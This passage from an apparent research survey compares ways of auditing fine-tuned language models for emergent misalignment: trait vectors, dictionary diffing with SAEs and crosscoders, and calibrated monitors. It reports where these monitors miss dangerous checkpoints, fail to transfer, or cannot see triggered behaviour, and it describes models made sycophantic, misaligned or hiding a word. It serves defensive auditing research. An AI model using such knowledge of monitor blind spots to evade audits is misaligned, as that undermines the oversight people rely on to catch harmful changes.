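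For the same reason, narrowing the search saves few prompts. Vetter and colleagues found that only 7% to 27% of latents shifted at all after fine-tuning. Even if an auditor could rule out 93% of the 2.1 million latents beforehand, testing the rest would still take about 4.5 times as many prompts as testing a single direction, down from 5.3 times for the full set. The auditor would also have to use separate data to rule latents out. If they kept only the latents that shifted and then tested those on the same prompts, correcting for the smaller number would leave out most of the latents they had searched.

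### When a poor guess beats a search

A trait vector rarely points exactly along the change. If the cosine between the two is $c$, the vector's reading changes by only $c\Delta$, and the auditor needs $1/c^2$ times as many prompts. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 needs four times as many, which is about the price of searching 20,480 latents. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even point:

$$\left(\frac{2.80}{c}\right)^2 = 5.55^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{2.80}{5.55} \approx 0.50$$

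For 2.1 million latents, the break-even value is $2.80/6.42 \approx 0.44$. The single trait vector needs fewer prompts above the break-even value, and a latent that points exactly along the change needs fewer below it.

The few measured cosines are fairly low. Kassem and colleagues built an evil persona vector for a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and compared it with their crosscoder's latents. The main misalignment latent had the highest cosine, about 0.17, and they mention earlier work that found values approaching 0.4. At 0.17, detecting the change in the example above would take about 1,090 prompts with a trait vector, against 123 with a search through 20,480 latents. However, these cosines compare a trait vector with a latent, and its cosine with the whole activation shift could be higher or lower.

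Using several trait vectors makes detecting a change more likely, because only the best of them has to fit and testing seven takes little more work than testing one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives some evidence that a few directions can be enough for emergent misalignment. Nadaf had a 14-billion-weight Qwen model read identical answers after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences to find a handful of directions before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Removing the handful he had found also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, so those directions contain more than misalignment.

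The calculation favors dictionaries because it assumes that some latent fits the change exactly. If the best latent has a cosine of $k$ with the change, the break-even point drops to $0.50k$, or $0.44k$ for the larger dictionary. With $k = 0.5$, a trait vector would need a cosine of only about 0.25 to be more reliable.

It also assumes equal noise in every direction, which could favor either method. A latent that is almost always silent has little noise, so a small change in it stands out. But if the change appears only on rare prompts, the test set may contain none of them, and no correction for multiple tests will help. Third, it assumes the prompts are independent. Twenty paraphrases of one question provide less evidence than twenty different questions, which makes both methods less reliable. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when latents overlap, or when the auditor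 can tolerate a few false alarms among the latents at the top of the list.

In practice, this is not a strong argument against dictionaries, because running a model on 165 prompts instead of 31 takes almost no extra compute. A harder problem for both methods is that, with enough prompts, nearly every fine-tuning run produces significant changes, even harmless runs such as those on careful sports stories.

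## What each method costs and how far it can be reused

The extra prompts for a dictionary search take almost no compute. Training a dictionary takes much more, as do the calibration runs that turn trait readings into an alarm. An auditor must do this work before the first audit, so the compute per audit depends on how many later audits can reuse it.

### Calibrating a monitor

Trait vectors take little compute to build. Nghiem and colleagues record 300 activations for each of their seven traits, or 2,100 per model, and the model only has to read the prompts. Most of the human work went into the 70 system prompts, which Claude Haiku drafted and the researchers selected and edited. Choosing a layer by steering takes more compute, since the model must write answers and another model must compare them, but it happens only once per model.

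After that, each checkpoint takes 115 prompts, seven dot products and one prediction from the regression. The behaviour test that this prediction replaces takes 72 written answers of up to 600 tokens and two calls to GPT-4o per answer, one to grade alignment and one to grade coherence.

Calibration takes the most work, and it uses that same behaviour test. Nghiem and colleagues did 48 calibration training runs across four models and tested 624 checkpoints, for a total of about 45,000 answers. An auditor with a single model would need a quarter of that, or 12 runs and about 11,200 answers.

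Testing the behaviour of 12 later runs at 13 checkpoints each would take just as many answers. The monitor therefore starts to save work after about a dozen further runs, or after 156 if the auditor would otherwise have tested only each finished model. Each alarm still requires a behaviour test. On the main test set, the random forest flagged 218 of 468 checkpoints, so testing only those would have taken 47% of the effort of testing them all. The saving is larger when most runs are harmless. A company that fine-tunes the same model every week could easily make up for the initial work, but an outside auditor who sees one model could not.

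### A dictionary for one pair or for many

A new crosscoder has to be trained for every pair of models. Kassem and colleagues need about 200 million tokens and 200,000 generated answers for each Delta-Crosscoder, and both models have to process all the tokens.

They give no running time, but others do for ordinary crosscoders. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares snapshots of a model from different points in pretraining, and its two-model crosscoder with 16,384 latents took about six hours to train on one Nvidia A100 processor. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained larger crosscoders, with 131,072 latents, on pairs of unrelated models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Running the two language models to collect activations took three of Nvidia's newer H100 processors about 24 hours, and training took one H100 another 24, for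 a total of about 96 processor-hours per pair. Labelling the latents then took about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus per experiment, or nearly four per latent.

Auditors may need to train more than one crosscoder, because the latents found can vary with the random seed. When Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama and Qwen comparison with different seeds, a Qwen latent for alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions appeared in all three runs. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in only two, so an auditor who trained once could have missed it. Every seed can use the same stored activations, so three crosscoders would take about 144 processor-hours instead of 288.

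An SAE trained on the base model alone can be reused for many audits. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training an SAE on 1.5 billion tokens takes about 12 hours on one H100. Wang and colleagues trained their GPT-4o dictionary on 136 billion tokens, enough for 680 Delta-Crosscoders, and each token probably took more compute because the dictionary was so much larger. But they used that one frozen dictionary for every GPT-4o fine-tune in their study.

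For open-weight models, somebody else has often already trained the dictionary, as with the published SAEs that Vetter and colleagues used. Auditors can also reuse what they learn about a latent. Once somebody has found the toxic persona latent and tested it by steering, reading it on the next fine-tune takes a handful of prompts, whereas someone has to interpret the latents of every new crosscoder from scratch. This reuse only works while the dictionary still fits the fine-tuned model, and Wang and colleagues expect that longer fine-tuning may require crosscoders.

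### Steering and reading the candidates

With a reused dictionary, most of the work comes after the ranking. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 latents on 44 prompts, which takes at least 44,000 graded answers. They also tried 15 strengths on the best 40 latents, which adds 26,400. The total is about six times the number needed to calibrate the seven-trait monitor for one model. Vetter and colleagues avoided much of this work by using labels to cut the candidates to 126 across four models.

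The Delta-Crosscoder needs much less of this work. Kassem and colleagues check three latents per pair. Their standard steering test runs nine open-ended prompts at 11 strengths for each latent, or about 300 answers per pair. In most cases only the top latent mattered. With a larger dictionary of about 114,000 latents, roughly six related latents mattered, compared with one or two in the smaller dictionary.

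They present this as less work than searching through 1,000 latents. That is true for a single audit if training the crosscoder takes little compute compared with the steering. By the tenth audit of the same base model, reusing the SAE probably takes less work, because the auditor can start with the latents that mattered in the first nine.

The short list also depends on the models differing in one narrow way. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 6,554 latents for each model and had to filter them by label before steering, because most did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. A fine-tune on varied data might need similar filtering. They describe the method as a first screening step.

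### Moving a monitor to new conditions

A monitor is worth calibrating only if it keeps working on later runs, which may differ from the calibration runs in several ways. The table shows how well Nghiem and colleagues' random forest performed on their held-out datasets when one condition changed.

| Condition that changed | Recalibrated | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
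| None | – | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| All 70 system prompts reworded | Regression only | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | No | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| New model, Phi-4 (14 billion weights) | No | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| New model, Qwen 2.5 14B | No | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| New model, Qwen 2.5 14B | Yes | 16.4% | 0.0% |

Rewording the prompts lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.989 to 0.984, so the monitor still ranked checkpoints well. But the 6% threshold no longer suited its predictions, and lowering it to 5.1% cut the miss rate to 4.6%.

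The same thing happened on a larger scale with full fine-tuning, where gradient boosting missed 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints and the random forest missed almost the same share, although the AUROC stayed above 0.92 for both. Under LoRA, the drift builds up over about 60 training steps. Under full fine-tuning, it reaches its final size within 10, and the regression then predicts too little misalignment. A threshold of 3.5% would have reduced the random forest's misses to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues found that value from the test results, which an auditor could not do.

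Some of the misses came from data that had looked safe. Every LoRA run on the number sequences stayed below the danger line, but Llama reached 9.3% misaligned answers on them after full fine-tuning, and the monitor missed 23 of those checkpoints. The overall miss rate may also be too low. Mistral produced incoherent text on the same data, so Nghiem and colleagues exclude it from their claims about detection. Their total of 468 checkpoints still includes its checkpoints, none of which the monitor missed. Without them, the miss rate could be as high as 24%.

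The auditor has to build new trait vectors for each model, but can try to reuse the regression fitted to the four smaller models. How well it will work on a new model is hard to predict from the similarities between models. The four included a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, yet the regression failed on Qwen 2.5 14B and worked on Phi-4, which shared a family with none of them. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest predicted less than 6% for all 55 dangerous checkpoints, while ridge regression missed 34.5% of them. The simpler ridge regression was therefore safer to reuse on that model, although it had done much worse within the calibrated setting.

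One reason for the poor transfer may be that different traits matter in different models. Nghiem and colleagues ranked the seven traits by how much the detector's performance dropped when each was removed, and the rankings for Llama, Mistral and Qwen were nearly unrelated, with a median correlation of 0.04. The only way to know whether a monitor has transferred is to measure the new model's behaviour, which is most of the work of recalibrating the monitor.

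Trait vectors can transfer between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a sycophancy vector from Llama, found the crosscoder latents whose Llama directions matched it best, and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in much the same way. Building a new vector takes far less compute than training a crosscoder, so transferring one would mostly help with a model that refuses to act out the trait.

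### Longer training and bad starting points

Longer training causes false alarms. Training for 626 steps on harmless instruction data moved the models so far along the main axis that an alarm based only on that distance flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues added a long harmless run to the calibration data and gave the detector three inputs: distance, number of steps, and distance per step. The new detector caught every dangerous checkpoint in the long runs on financial advice. It raised no false alarms on three models and flagged 2.8% of safe checkpoints on Gemma.

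That success is somewhat fragile. The detector outputs a probability and flags a checkpoint when it exceeds 50%. A 40% threshold would have flagged 25% of Qwen's safe checkpoints, and a 60% threshold would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous ones. The same kind of detector did worse when given all seven traits plus the step count, flagging 95% of Llama's safe checkpoints. That version does best on short runs but is a poor choice for long ones.

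In nine runs where fine-tuning started from an already misaligned model, the monitor never raised an alarm. This is probably because it measures change from the starting model, and a model that stays misaligned changes very little. After recalibration, the monitor flagged every safe checkpoint when the threshold for "dangerous" was set anywhere from 5% to 15% misaligned answers. It became selective only when Nghiem and colleagues raised the threshold to about 22%, and it then missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones.

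Dictionary diffing should have the same blind spot, because it also measures only change. With either method, the auditor can address this by comparing against an older version they trust, if one is available.

### Who has the access

Every method that reads activations requires either the model's weights or a provider willing to run the model and share its activations. The requirements differ mostly in what else the auditor must have.

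| Method | Base model | Intermediate checkpoints | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait vectors, read once | Yes | No | No |
| Calibrated monitor during training | Yes, and the means to fine-tune it | Yes | No, but similar data for calibration |
| Reused SAE | Yes, and an SAE that fits it | No | No |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Yes | No | Optional |
| Subtracting a harmless fine-tune | Useful as a second comparison | No | Yes, with a harmless version |

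A model's developer has its weights, base model, checkpoints and training data. An outside auditor of an open-weight model has the final weights and usually the base model, if the publisher names it, but rarely the checkpoints or the data. The final weights and base model are enough for trait vectors, a published SAE or a Delta-Crosscoder. A customer who fine-tunes a commercial model through its provider has the data but normally not the weights, so they have to rely on comparing answers. Only OpenAI, or someone it gave access to, could have run the GPT-4o study.

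An outside auditor with the base model could also calibrate a monitor, since that takes only 12 short fine-tuning runs and a grader. But the auditor would have to guess how the suspect model was trained, for how long and from what starting point. Even if only the guess about the training method were wrong, the monitor could miss a fifth of the dangerous cases.

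## What each result tells the auditor

The name of a trait vector or latent may not fit what it measures, whether somebody chose the name before or after the measurement. If an audit finds that a model's honesty reading fell by 6 and that a latent named "toxic persona" rose, the model may not have become dishonest or toxic, and an auditor who trusts the names could look for the wrong problem.

### Reading seven traits together

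Nghiem and colleagues describe their seven traits as a joint coordinate system and warn against treating them as separate tests of behaviour. The overlap between the trait directions is a good reason to follow this advice. In Mistral, the two most similar directions have a cosine of 0.64. Suppose that honesty and harmlessness have a cosine of 0.6, and that fine-tuning moves a model by −10 purely along the harmlessness direction. The honesty reading would then fall by 6, even though the change was not specific to honesty.

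The auditor knows the overlap, so they can solve for the movement along each direction:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -10 \\ -6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

The solution is $a = -10$ for harmlessness and $b = 0$ for honesty. This works only if the listed traits account for the shift. If the model moved along an unlisted direction that overlaps with honesty, solving the equations would assign some of that movement to honesty.

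Even a corrected reading can fail to measure the trait it is named after. Fine-tuning Gemma on school mathematics lowered its harmlessness reading without making any checkpoint dangerous, perhaps because any narrow fine-tuning moves a chat model away from its assistant behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible. It finds that 240 trait vectors, for traits such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", differ mainly in how much the model resembles its default assistant.

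The traits that help detection most differ between models. The median correlation between the rankings is 0.04, although the rankings for Llama and Qwen are fairly similar (0.68) and Mistral's resembles neither. Honesty is the most useful trait in Mistral and the sixth of seven in the other two, yet a detector that used honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints across all the models. Both results can hold because removing honesty barely affects detection when other traits carry the same information. A trait's usefulness to the detector is therefore weak evidence that the misbehaviour involves that trait.

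### What goes into an "evil" vector

A trait vector is an average over examples, so its meaning depends on those examples. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the answers behind their "evil" vectors into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, which cover harm done as a means to an end, in response to a wounded ego, in the name of an ideal, or for pleasure. Answers in the wounded-ego and ideal categories were rare throughout pretraining. A fine-tuned model that had begun to justify violence for a cause might therefore raise the "evil" reading less than the vector's name suggests.

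They sorted the "sycophantic" answers too, by whether the model validated the user's emotions, avoided raising a problem directly, or accepted a doubtful premise. Emotional validation was rare, so this vector may be a poor test for whether a model tells distressed users whatever comforts them. The mix of types partly reflects the extraction prompts and also varies between models. Indirect answers became less common during training in OLMo-3 but not in Apertus-8B, the second model they studied.

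The format of the examples matters less. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built "evil" vectors for the pretrained model from descriptions of a character, from dialogue and from stories, then steered with each vector in all three formats. Each vector increased evil by an average of 9.9 to 12.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Every combination had a statistically significant effect except the dialogue vector tested on stories. So the vectors are similar enough to share one name, even though each format brings out somewhat different versions of the trait.

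Written definitions make trait names less ambiguous. Zeng and colleagues describe what both low and high scores mean for each of their 53 traits. Without a description of low scores, a fall in "evil" could mean the model has become kinder or just blander.

### The same trait under another persona

Auditors normally build trait vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) reports that the vector for a trait, such as assertiveness, has a different direction when researchers rebuild it while a prompt makes the model play another persona. These differences were consistent, and the effects of steering and how well detectors worked varied with them.

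If Wang and colleagues are right that training on bad advice strengthens a toxic persona, trait vectors may become less reliable for auditing emergent misalignment as the model becomes more dangerous. However, the ICML experiments changed personas with prompts, and it is unclear whether a short fine-tune changes the trait directions as much as prompts do.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong, 2026) finds that the model computes refusal in earlier layers, while its late layers control whether it expresses the refusal, and that the persona affects this control. An auditor's refusal reading from a middle layer could therefore stay high in a model that has stopped refusing.

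Some directions do carry over between personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a preference direction on the default assistant and found that it steered choices under six personas. But it could also strengthen whichever persona was active, so the same steering could favour different choices under different personas.

An auditor can check for this problem by rebuilding each trait vector in the fine-tuned model with the same prompts and comparing it with the original. Nghiem and colleagues got an average cosine of 0.88 when they reworded the prompts without changing the model. A much lower value after fine-tuning would give the auditor reason to doubt that the trait name still applies. The check takes only 300 short readings per trait.

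### False facts that look like sycophancy

In *Knowingly Wrong*, the hardest test of trait names so far, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports that were wrong but harmless in content. The more obviously wrong the answers were, the more misaligned the model became. For mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% with slightly wrong solutions to over 60% with absurd ones.

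They also taught the model one false fact at a time, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union. They generated the training answers with two kinds of prompts. In the instructed version, they told the model to base its answers on the false claim and never admit that it was false. In the immersive version, they described a world in which the claim was true. They deleted the prompts before fine-tuning, so the model trained only on questions and answers.

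The instructed version caused more misalignment on 11 of 12 facts, probably because the model's answers conflicted with what it still represented as true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues applied a truth detector to each instructed model's activations to measure how strongly they still favoured the true fact. This measure had a 0.96 correlation with misaligned answers.

They then tested whether trait vectors could have given a warning before training, by running the training data through the base model and projecting the activations onto eight vectors. Both false versions of the data had higher readings for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than the matching true answers. These traits fit false data, and the vectors detected something that two content filters missed, as the filters flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset. But the readings for the two false versions were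 similar, although one was much more harmful to train on.

The instructed version had a higher sycophancy reading than the other version on all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations, but its evil reading tended to be lower. An auditor who chose the dataset with the lower evil reading would often have chosen the one that caused more misalignment.

A plain statement about a referendum doesn't flatter the user. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that the sycophancy vector picked up how they generated the data, because a prompt to assert a claim without qualification already asks for compliance. Their summary that persona vectors cannot tell the versions apart is slightly too strong, since the sycophancy vector separated them on every fact. Still, an auditor would not have known beforehand to watch that vector, or taken its reading as a sign of broad misalignment.

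The vectors had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out examples of their own traits, so they were not badly built. But a vector can perfectly detect a trait when a model is asked to act it out and still poorly predict how training on a dataset will change a model.

The subject of the data also affects the readings. In a smaller Qwen model, the dishonesty reading rose as the answers became more wrong in each of the four domains, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Across all 20 datasets, its correlation with the misalignment that followed was only 0.05, partly because the sports answers all had low dishonesty readings. For the Machiavellianism reading, the correlation was 0.78. An auditor should therefore compare each reading with one from a matching control on the same subject.

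These tests projected the training data, whereas most audits compare finished models. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected the fine-tuned models' answers to 50 neutral questions, the readings for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose most, and they rose further when the training data was more wrong. These traits match the models' behavior. So comparing the finished models may still work, even though the two versions were hard to tell apart in advance.

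### Naming a latent from its texts

A latent's name depends on which texts someone read before choosing it. Wang and colleagues used o3's descriptions, the highest-scoring passages from web pages and chatbot conversations, and the tokens whose vectors aligned most closely with each latent's direction.

These sources don't always suggest the same name. One of the toxic persona latent's highest-scoring web passages is a news report about awards that mock sexist remarks. "Offensive quotations" would be a reasonable name based on the web text alone, but "persona" makes more sense given the role-play jailbreaks among the chats. The toxic persona latent's token list contains "killing" and "assault", but also "/car" and "allot". The list for the "sarcastic advice" latent includes "mission" and "cycles", which don't suggest sarcasm.

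These latents are hard to label partly because they follow the character of a long passage, and their highest scores often fall on unremarkable words. Other labels are too literal. For example, the SAE method that Kempf and colleagues tested identified pipe and hyphen characters where a language model identified tables.

Even a well-chosen name for a latent covers only part of what a model does. The toxic persona latent steers GPT-4o towards illegal recommendations but not factual errors, so an auditor could not infer false answers from its name. Wang and colleagues compared the misbehaviours each latent caused with those each fine-tuned model showed, and no latent matched any model. Models trained on insecure code tended to talk about wanting control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to give users harmful advice. Training on subtly wrong advice also made the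 "understatement" latent more active. So auditors should also read latents as a group, much as Nghiem and colleagues recommend for traits.

### One latent or six

The number of latents that represent a behaviour depends on the size of the dictionary. In their larger dictionary, Kassem and colleagues found about six related latents instead of one or two, each tied to a different kind of harmful behaviour. Six changed latents are therefore not necessarily six problems, and counts from different dictionaries can't be compared.

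When a larger dictionary splits a broad latent into narrower ones, the auditor gets more specific names, but the behaviour can rank lower. Suppose the broad latent's average score rises by 3, more than any other latent's. If it is split into six, each new latent might rise by only 0.5 and rank below a harmless formatting latent that rises by 1. This affects rankings by average score, such as Wang and colleagues'. Kassem and colleagues rank by the relative length of the two models' directions, which splitting does not necessarily reduce.

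A small dictionary has the opposite problem and can combine separate concepts in one latent. Kassem and colleagues also call their main misalignment latent a "toxic persona", but it scores high on sexual role-play, manipulation and talk of cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency talk probably comes from the fine-tuning data, which was risky financial advice, so the latent mixes the subject of the training with its side effects. In models trained on bad medical advice, steering with the main latent often produced risky financial suggestions and little about medicine. An auditor who guessed the training data from those answers would probably have been wrong.

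### Comparing a latent with a trait vector

Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder for the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice had 17,920 latents. The main misalignment latent was the closest of these to the "evil" persona vector, but its cosine similarity to that vector was only 0.171.

That is too high to be chance, since the largest of 17,920 random cosines in 3,584 dimensions would typically be about 0.07. The true chance level is probably somewhat higher, because real directions in a model are less evenly spread than random ones. Still, it is reassuring that a search with no list of traits singled out the latent nearest to the direction an auditor with a list would have chosen.

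But the two directions are mostly different. A cosine of 0.171 means the vector accounts for $0.171^2 \approx 3\%$ of the latent's squared length. If fine-tuning moved the model's activations by 10 along the latent, the evil reading would rise by only 1.7.

Kassem and colleagues suggest that their latent resembles each kind of misalignment only weakly because it combines several kinds. That probably explains part of it. But if the latent were an equal mixture of $n$ perpendicular traits, its cosine with each would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a cosine of 0.171 would require about 34 traits. It seems more likely that the latent also contains things other than misalignment, such as the financial subject matter.

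The same latent had a cosine of 0.175 with a vector for refusal, slightly higher than with evil. An auditor who named latents after the nearest trait vector would have called it "refusal". Yet adding it makes the model misaligned, and a separate latent controls whether the model refuses. Perhaps the evil and refusal vectors both respond to harmful requests, which one character meets with cruelty and another with refusal. An auditor can use small cosines to help decide which latents to examine first, but not to name them.

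### Checking a name by steering

Steering can test whether a trait vector or dictionary feature is named correctly, but a detector's accuracy cannot. In Mistral, the random forest missed at most four of the dangerous checkpoints, even though steering gave almost no support for the seven trait names.

If a vector is named correctly, steering with it should change the named trait more than the others. Nghiem and colleagues tested only whether each vector changed its own trait. An auditor could grade the same answers on all seven traits. With 20 prompts, one layer and one strength, this would take 1,960 comparisons instead of 280, but no new answers from the audited model. If steering towards honesty raised harmlessness just as much, the auditor would know not to interpret the honesty reading alone.

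*Persona Non Grata* (2026) shows why the other behaviours need checking. In one of its models, the conscientiousness vector points away from refusal more than any other personality trait vector, so steering the model towards conscientiousness, which sounds safe, makes it less likely to refuse. The paper also finds that steering and prompting for the same persona produce different activations, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.20. A steered model is therefore an imperfect stand-in for one that acquired the trait another way, and fine-tuning may differ from both steering and prompting.

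Kassem and colleagues steer both models, adding a latent to the base model to test whether its direction can produce the behaviour and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Adding their main misalignment latent caused strong misalignment, but subtracting it had a weaker effect in suppressing it. Other directions probably contribute to the fine-tuned model's behaviour, so calling this one "the misalignment latent" would overstate its role.

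A correct name can also fail a steering test if the prompts don't bring out the behaviour. Steering had little effect on the cat-preferring model with general prompts. When Kassem and colleagues asked about its favourite animal and subtracted the latent, it stopped mentioning cats and said it had no favourite. For the model that hid the word "gold", steering produced riddles and hints but never the word itself. The word appeared in the texts on which the latent scored highest, so the auditor needed those texts to learn what the riddles were about.

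## Which method finds changes nobody anticipated

An auditor can test a name for a change only after noticing the change, and noticing it is harder when nobody was looking for it. Fine-tuning can produce four kinds of unexpected change. It can cause a commonly listed trait through data that nobody suspected, or a trait that no list includes. It can also plant a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a rare trigger, or change the activations without changing any answer the auditor sees.

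| Unanticipated change | Trait vectors | Dictionary diffing | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed trait, unsuspected data | Can see it, if the calibration runs included dangerous ones | Can see it, if a latent fits | Can see it, if the questions bring it out |
| Trait on no list | See only its overlap with listed traits | Can see it, if the dictionary has the latent and someone recognises it | Can see it, if it is common enough to describe |
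| Behaviour behind a rare trigger | Need the trigger in the test prompts | Needs the trigger in the text | Needs the trigger in the prompts |
| Change that no answer shows | The readings can move, but an alarm fitted to answers ignores them | Can see it, if a latent fits | Cannot see it |

### A familiar trait from unsuspected data

In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was overly sycophantic. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that an open-ended comparison of the old and new versions could have flagged the problem before release. A sycophancy vector could probably have caught it too, with less work, because sycophancy was already a common concern. Both ideas are hypothetical.

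In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show how training with a correct reward can strengthen such a trait. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as that another person had suggested D, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect, because with four options, following a hint that is right at most 25% of the time earns no more reward than guessing.

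They describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is how strongly one answer shows it, and $\omega$ is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint ($s = 1$) and half do not ($s = 0$). If a step makes each hint-following answer 1.2 times as likely and each other answer 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is $0.5 \times 1.2 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, and the share of hint-following answers rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen without an explicit reward for following hints, as long as answers that follow them earn reward more often.

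The second term can mislead auditors who use trait vectors. It is zero when a judge grades the trait from the text, because the same answer is equally sycophantic before and after the step. But when $s$ is a projection, the same text can get a different score because the model now represents the trait along a different direction. Soubki and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on activations by freezing every layer up to the one they measured, which they say may be impractical in real training.

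That experiment also suggests a way to anticipate changes. Before training a 2-billion-weight Qwen model, Soubki and colleagues used a published SAE to pick five latents that were more active on correct answers to school mathematics problems, five that were more active on incorrect ones, and five controls with no clear link to correctness. Over 20 training steps, the first five generally rose, the next five generally fell, and the controls stayed near their starting levels overall. Before training begins, an auditor who knows the reward could therefore list the latents likely to change. The list would leave out rare concepts, because Soubki and colleagues considered only latents active on at least 10% of answers.

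### Calibrating without the dangerous category

A monitor that measures known traits still has to detect them after a model is trained on unfamiliar data. In the main test by Nghiem and colleagues, two of the three new datasets contained harmful advice, and so did one of the calibration datasets. To remove this overlap in a later analysis, they sorted eight datasets into six categories and refitted the random forests without any harmful medical, financial or professional advice. That left insecure code, compliance with harmful requests, the number sequences, the reckless sports stories and school mathematics. They then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from runs on the advice datasets, 316 of which were dangerous.

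The monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. When they removed the sports stories too, it missed 68.0%.

| Model | Dangerous calibration checkpoints, with sports | Missed | Dangerous calibration checkpoints, without sports | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 5.1% | 3 | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 1.0% | 65 | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 31.7% | 0 | 100.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 6.5% | 0 | 100.0% |
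| All four | 164 | 7.6% | 68 | 68.0% |

The complete failures on Qwen and Gemma were inevitable because a random forest predicts by averaging the misalignment rates it saw during calibration. If none of those rates was above 6%, no prediction can be either, and the alarm can never sound. The 68.0% therefore mostly reflects a shortage of dangerous examples, and is weaker evidence about whether the trait readings respond to bad advice. Mistral's result supports this, since its forest still had 65 dangerous examples to learn from, most of them from runs on insecure code and harmful requests, and these were enough for advice on quite different subjects.

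Calibration runs should include some that went clearly wrong, whatever their topic, though even that does not catch every surprise. Nine Mistral checkpoints trained on school mathematics, the harmless control, were above the danger line, and a forest calibrated on the other three calibration datasets missed all nine.

This analysis varies the cause of the danger but always tests for the same danger, broad misalignment. It uses the same 72 questions for every dataset, and the seven traits were a natural choice for detecting it. The result provides no evidence about traits that neither the questions nor the vectors cover.

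### How much seven directions leave out

For a trait on no list, what matters is how much of the activation shift the listed directions can register. Take seven perpendicular directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a shift that points in a random direction. Its squared length is the sum of its squared components along any 4,096 perpendicular axes. No axis is special, so each gets an average share of 1/4,096, and seven of them get

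$$\frac{7}{4096} \approx 0.17\%$$

A shift of length 10 would therefore produce seven readings with a combined length of about $10 \times \sqrt{0.0017} \approx 0.41$. The share of the squared length captured grows only in proportion to the number of perpendicular traits. It is 1.3% with 53 traits, the number Zeng and colleagues used, and capturing half would take 2,048.

Real shifts are not random. In each of Nghiem and colleagues' four models, the shifts lay close to a few directions, and the trait vectors surely capture far more than 0.17% of a shift towards emergent misalignment. An auditor can work out the share for each run. If $\Delta s$ is the column of trait readings and $G$ is the table of dot products between the trait vectors, then

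$$\text{share} = \frac{\Delta s^\top G^{-1} \Delta s}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

Without the factor $G^{-1}$, the formula would count the same movement twice when vectors overlap. Suppose again that the harmlessness and honesty vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and that the model moves by −10 purely along harmlessness, which gives readings of −10 on harmlessness and −6 on honesty. The squares of these readings add up to 136, but the shift's squared length is 100, which is what the formula gives.

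A monitor can raise an alarm even when this share is tiny, as the test with seven random directions showed, but the auditor cannot learn anything about what changed from such an alarm.

A very long list can instead mislabel a shift. Amjith and colleagues built 12,688 word directions, more than the number of dimensions, so any shift probably overlaps with at least one of them. Even if a shift had nothing to do with any of the words, the best match among that many random directions would still have a cosine of about 0.06. That match would account for less than 0.4% of the shift's squared length, but an auditor who looked only at the ranking might believe the word described the shift.

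### Dictionaries as tools for discovery

Peng and colleagues argue that poor results at detecting and steering known concepts should not discourage researchers from using SAEs, because SAEs are good at finding unknown ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not know that it predicts which headlines people click on.

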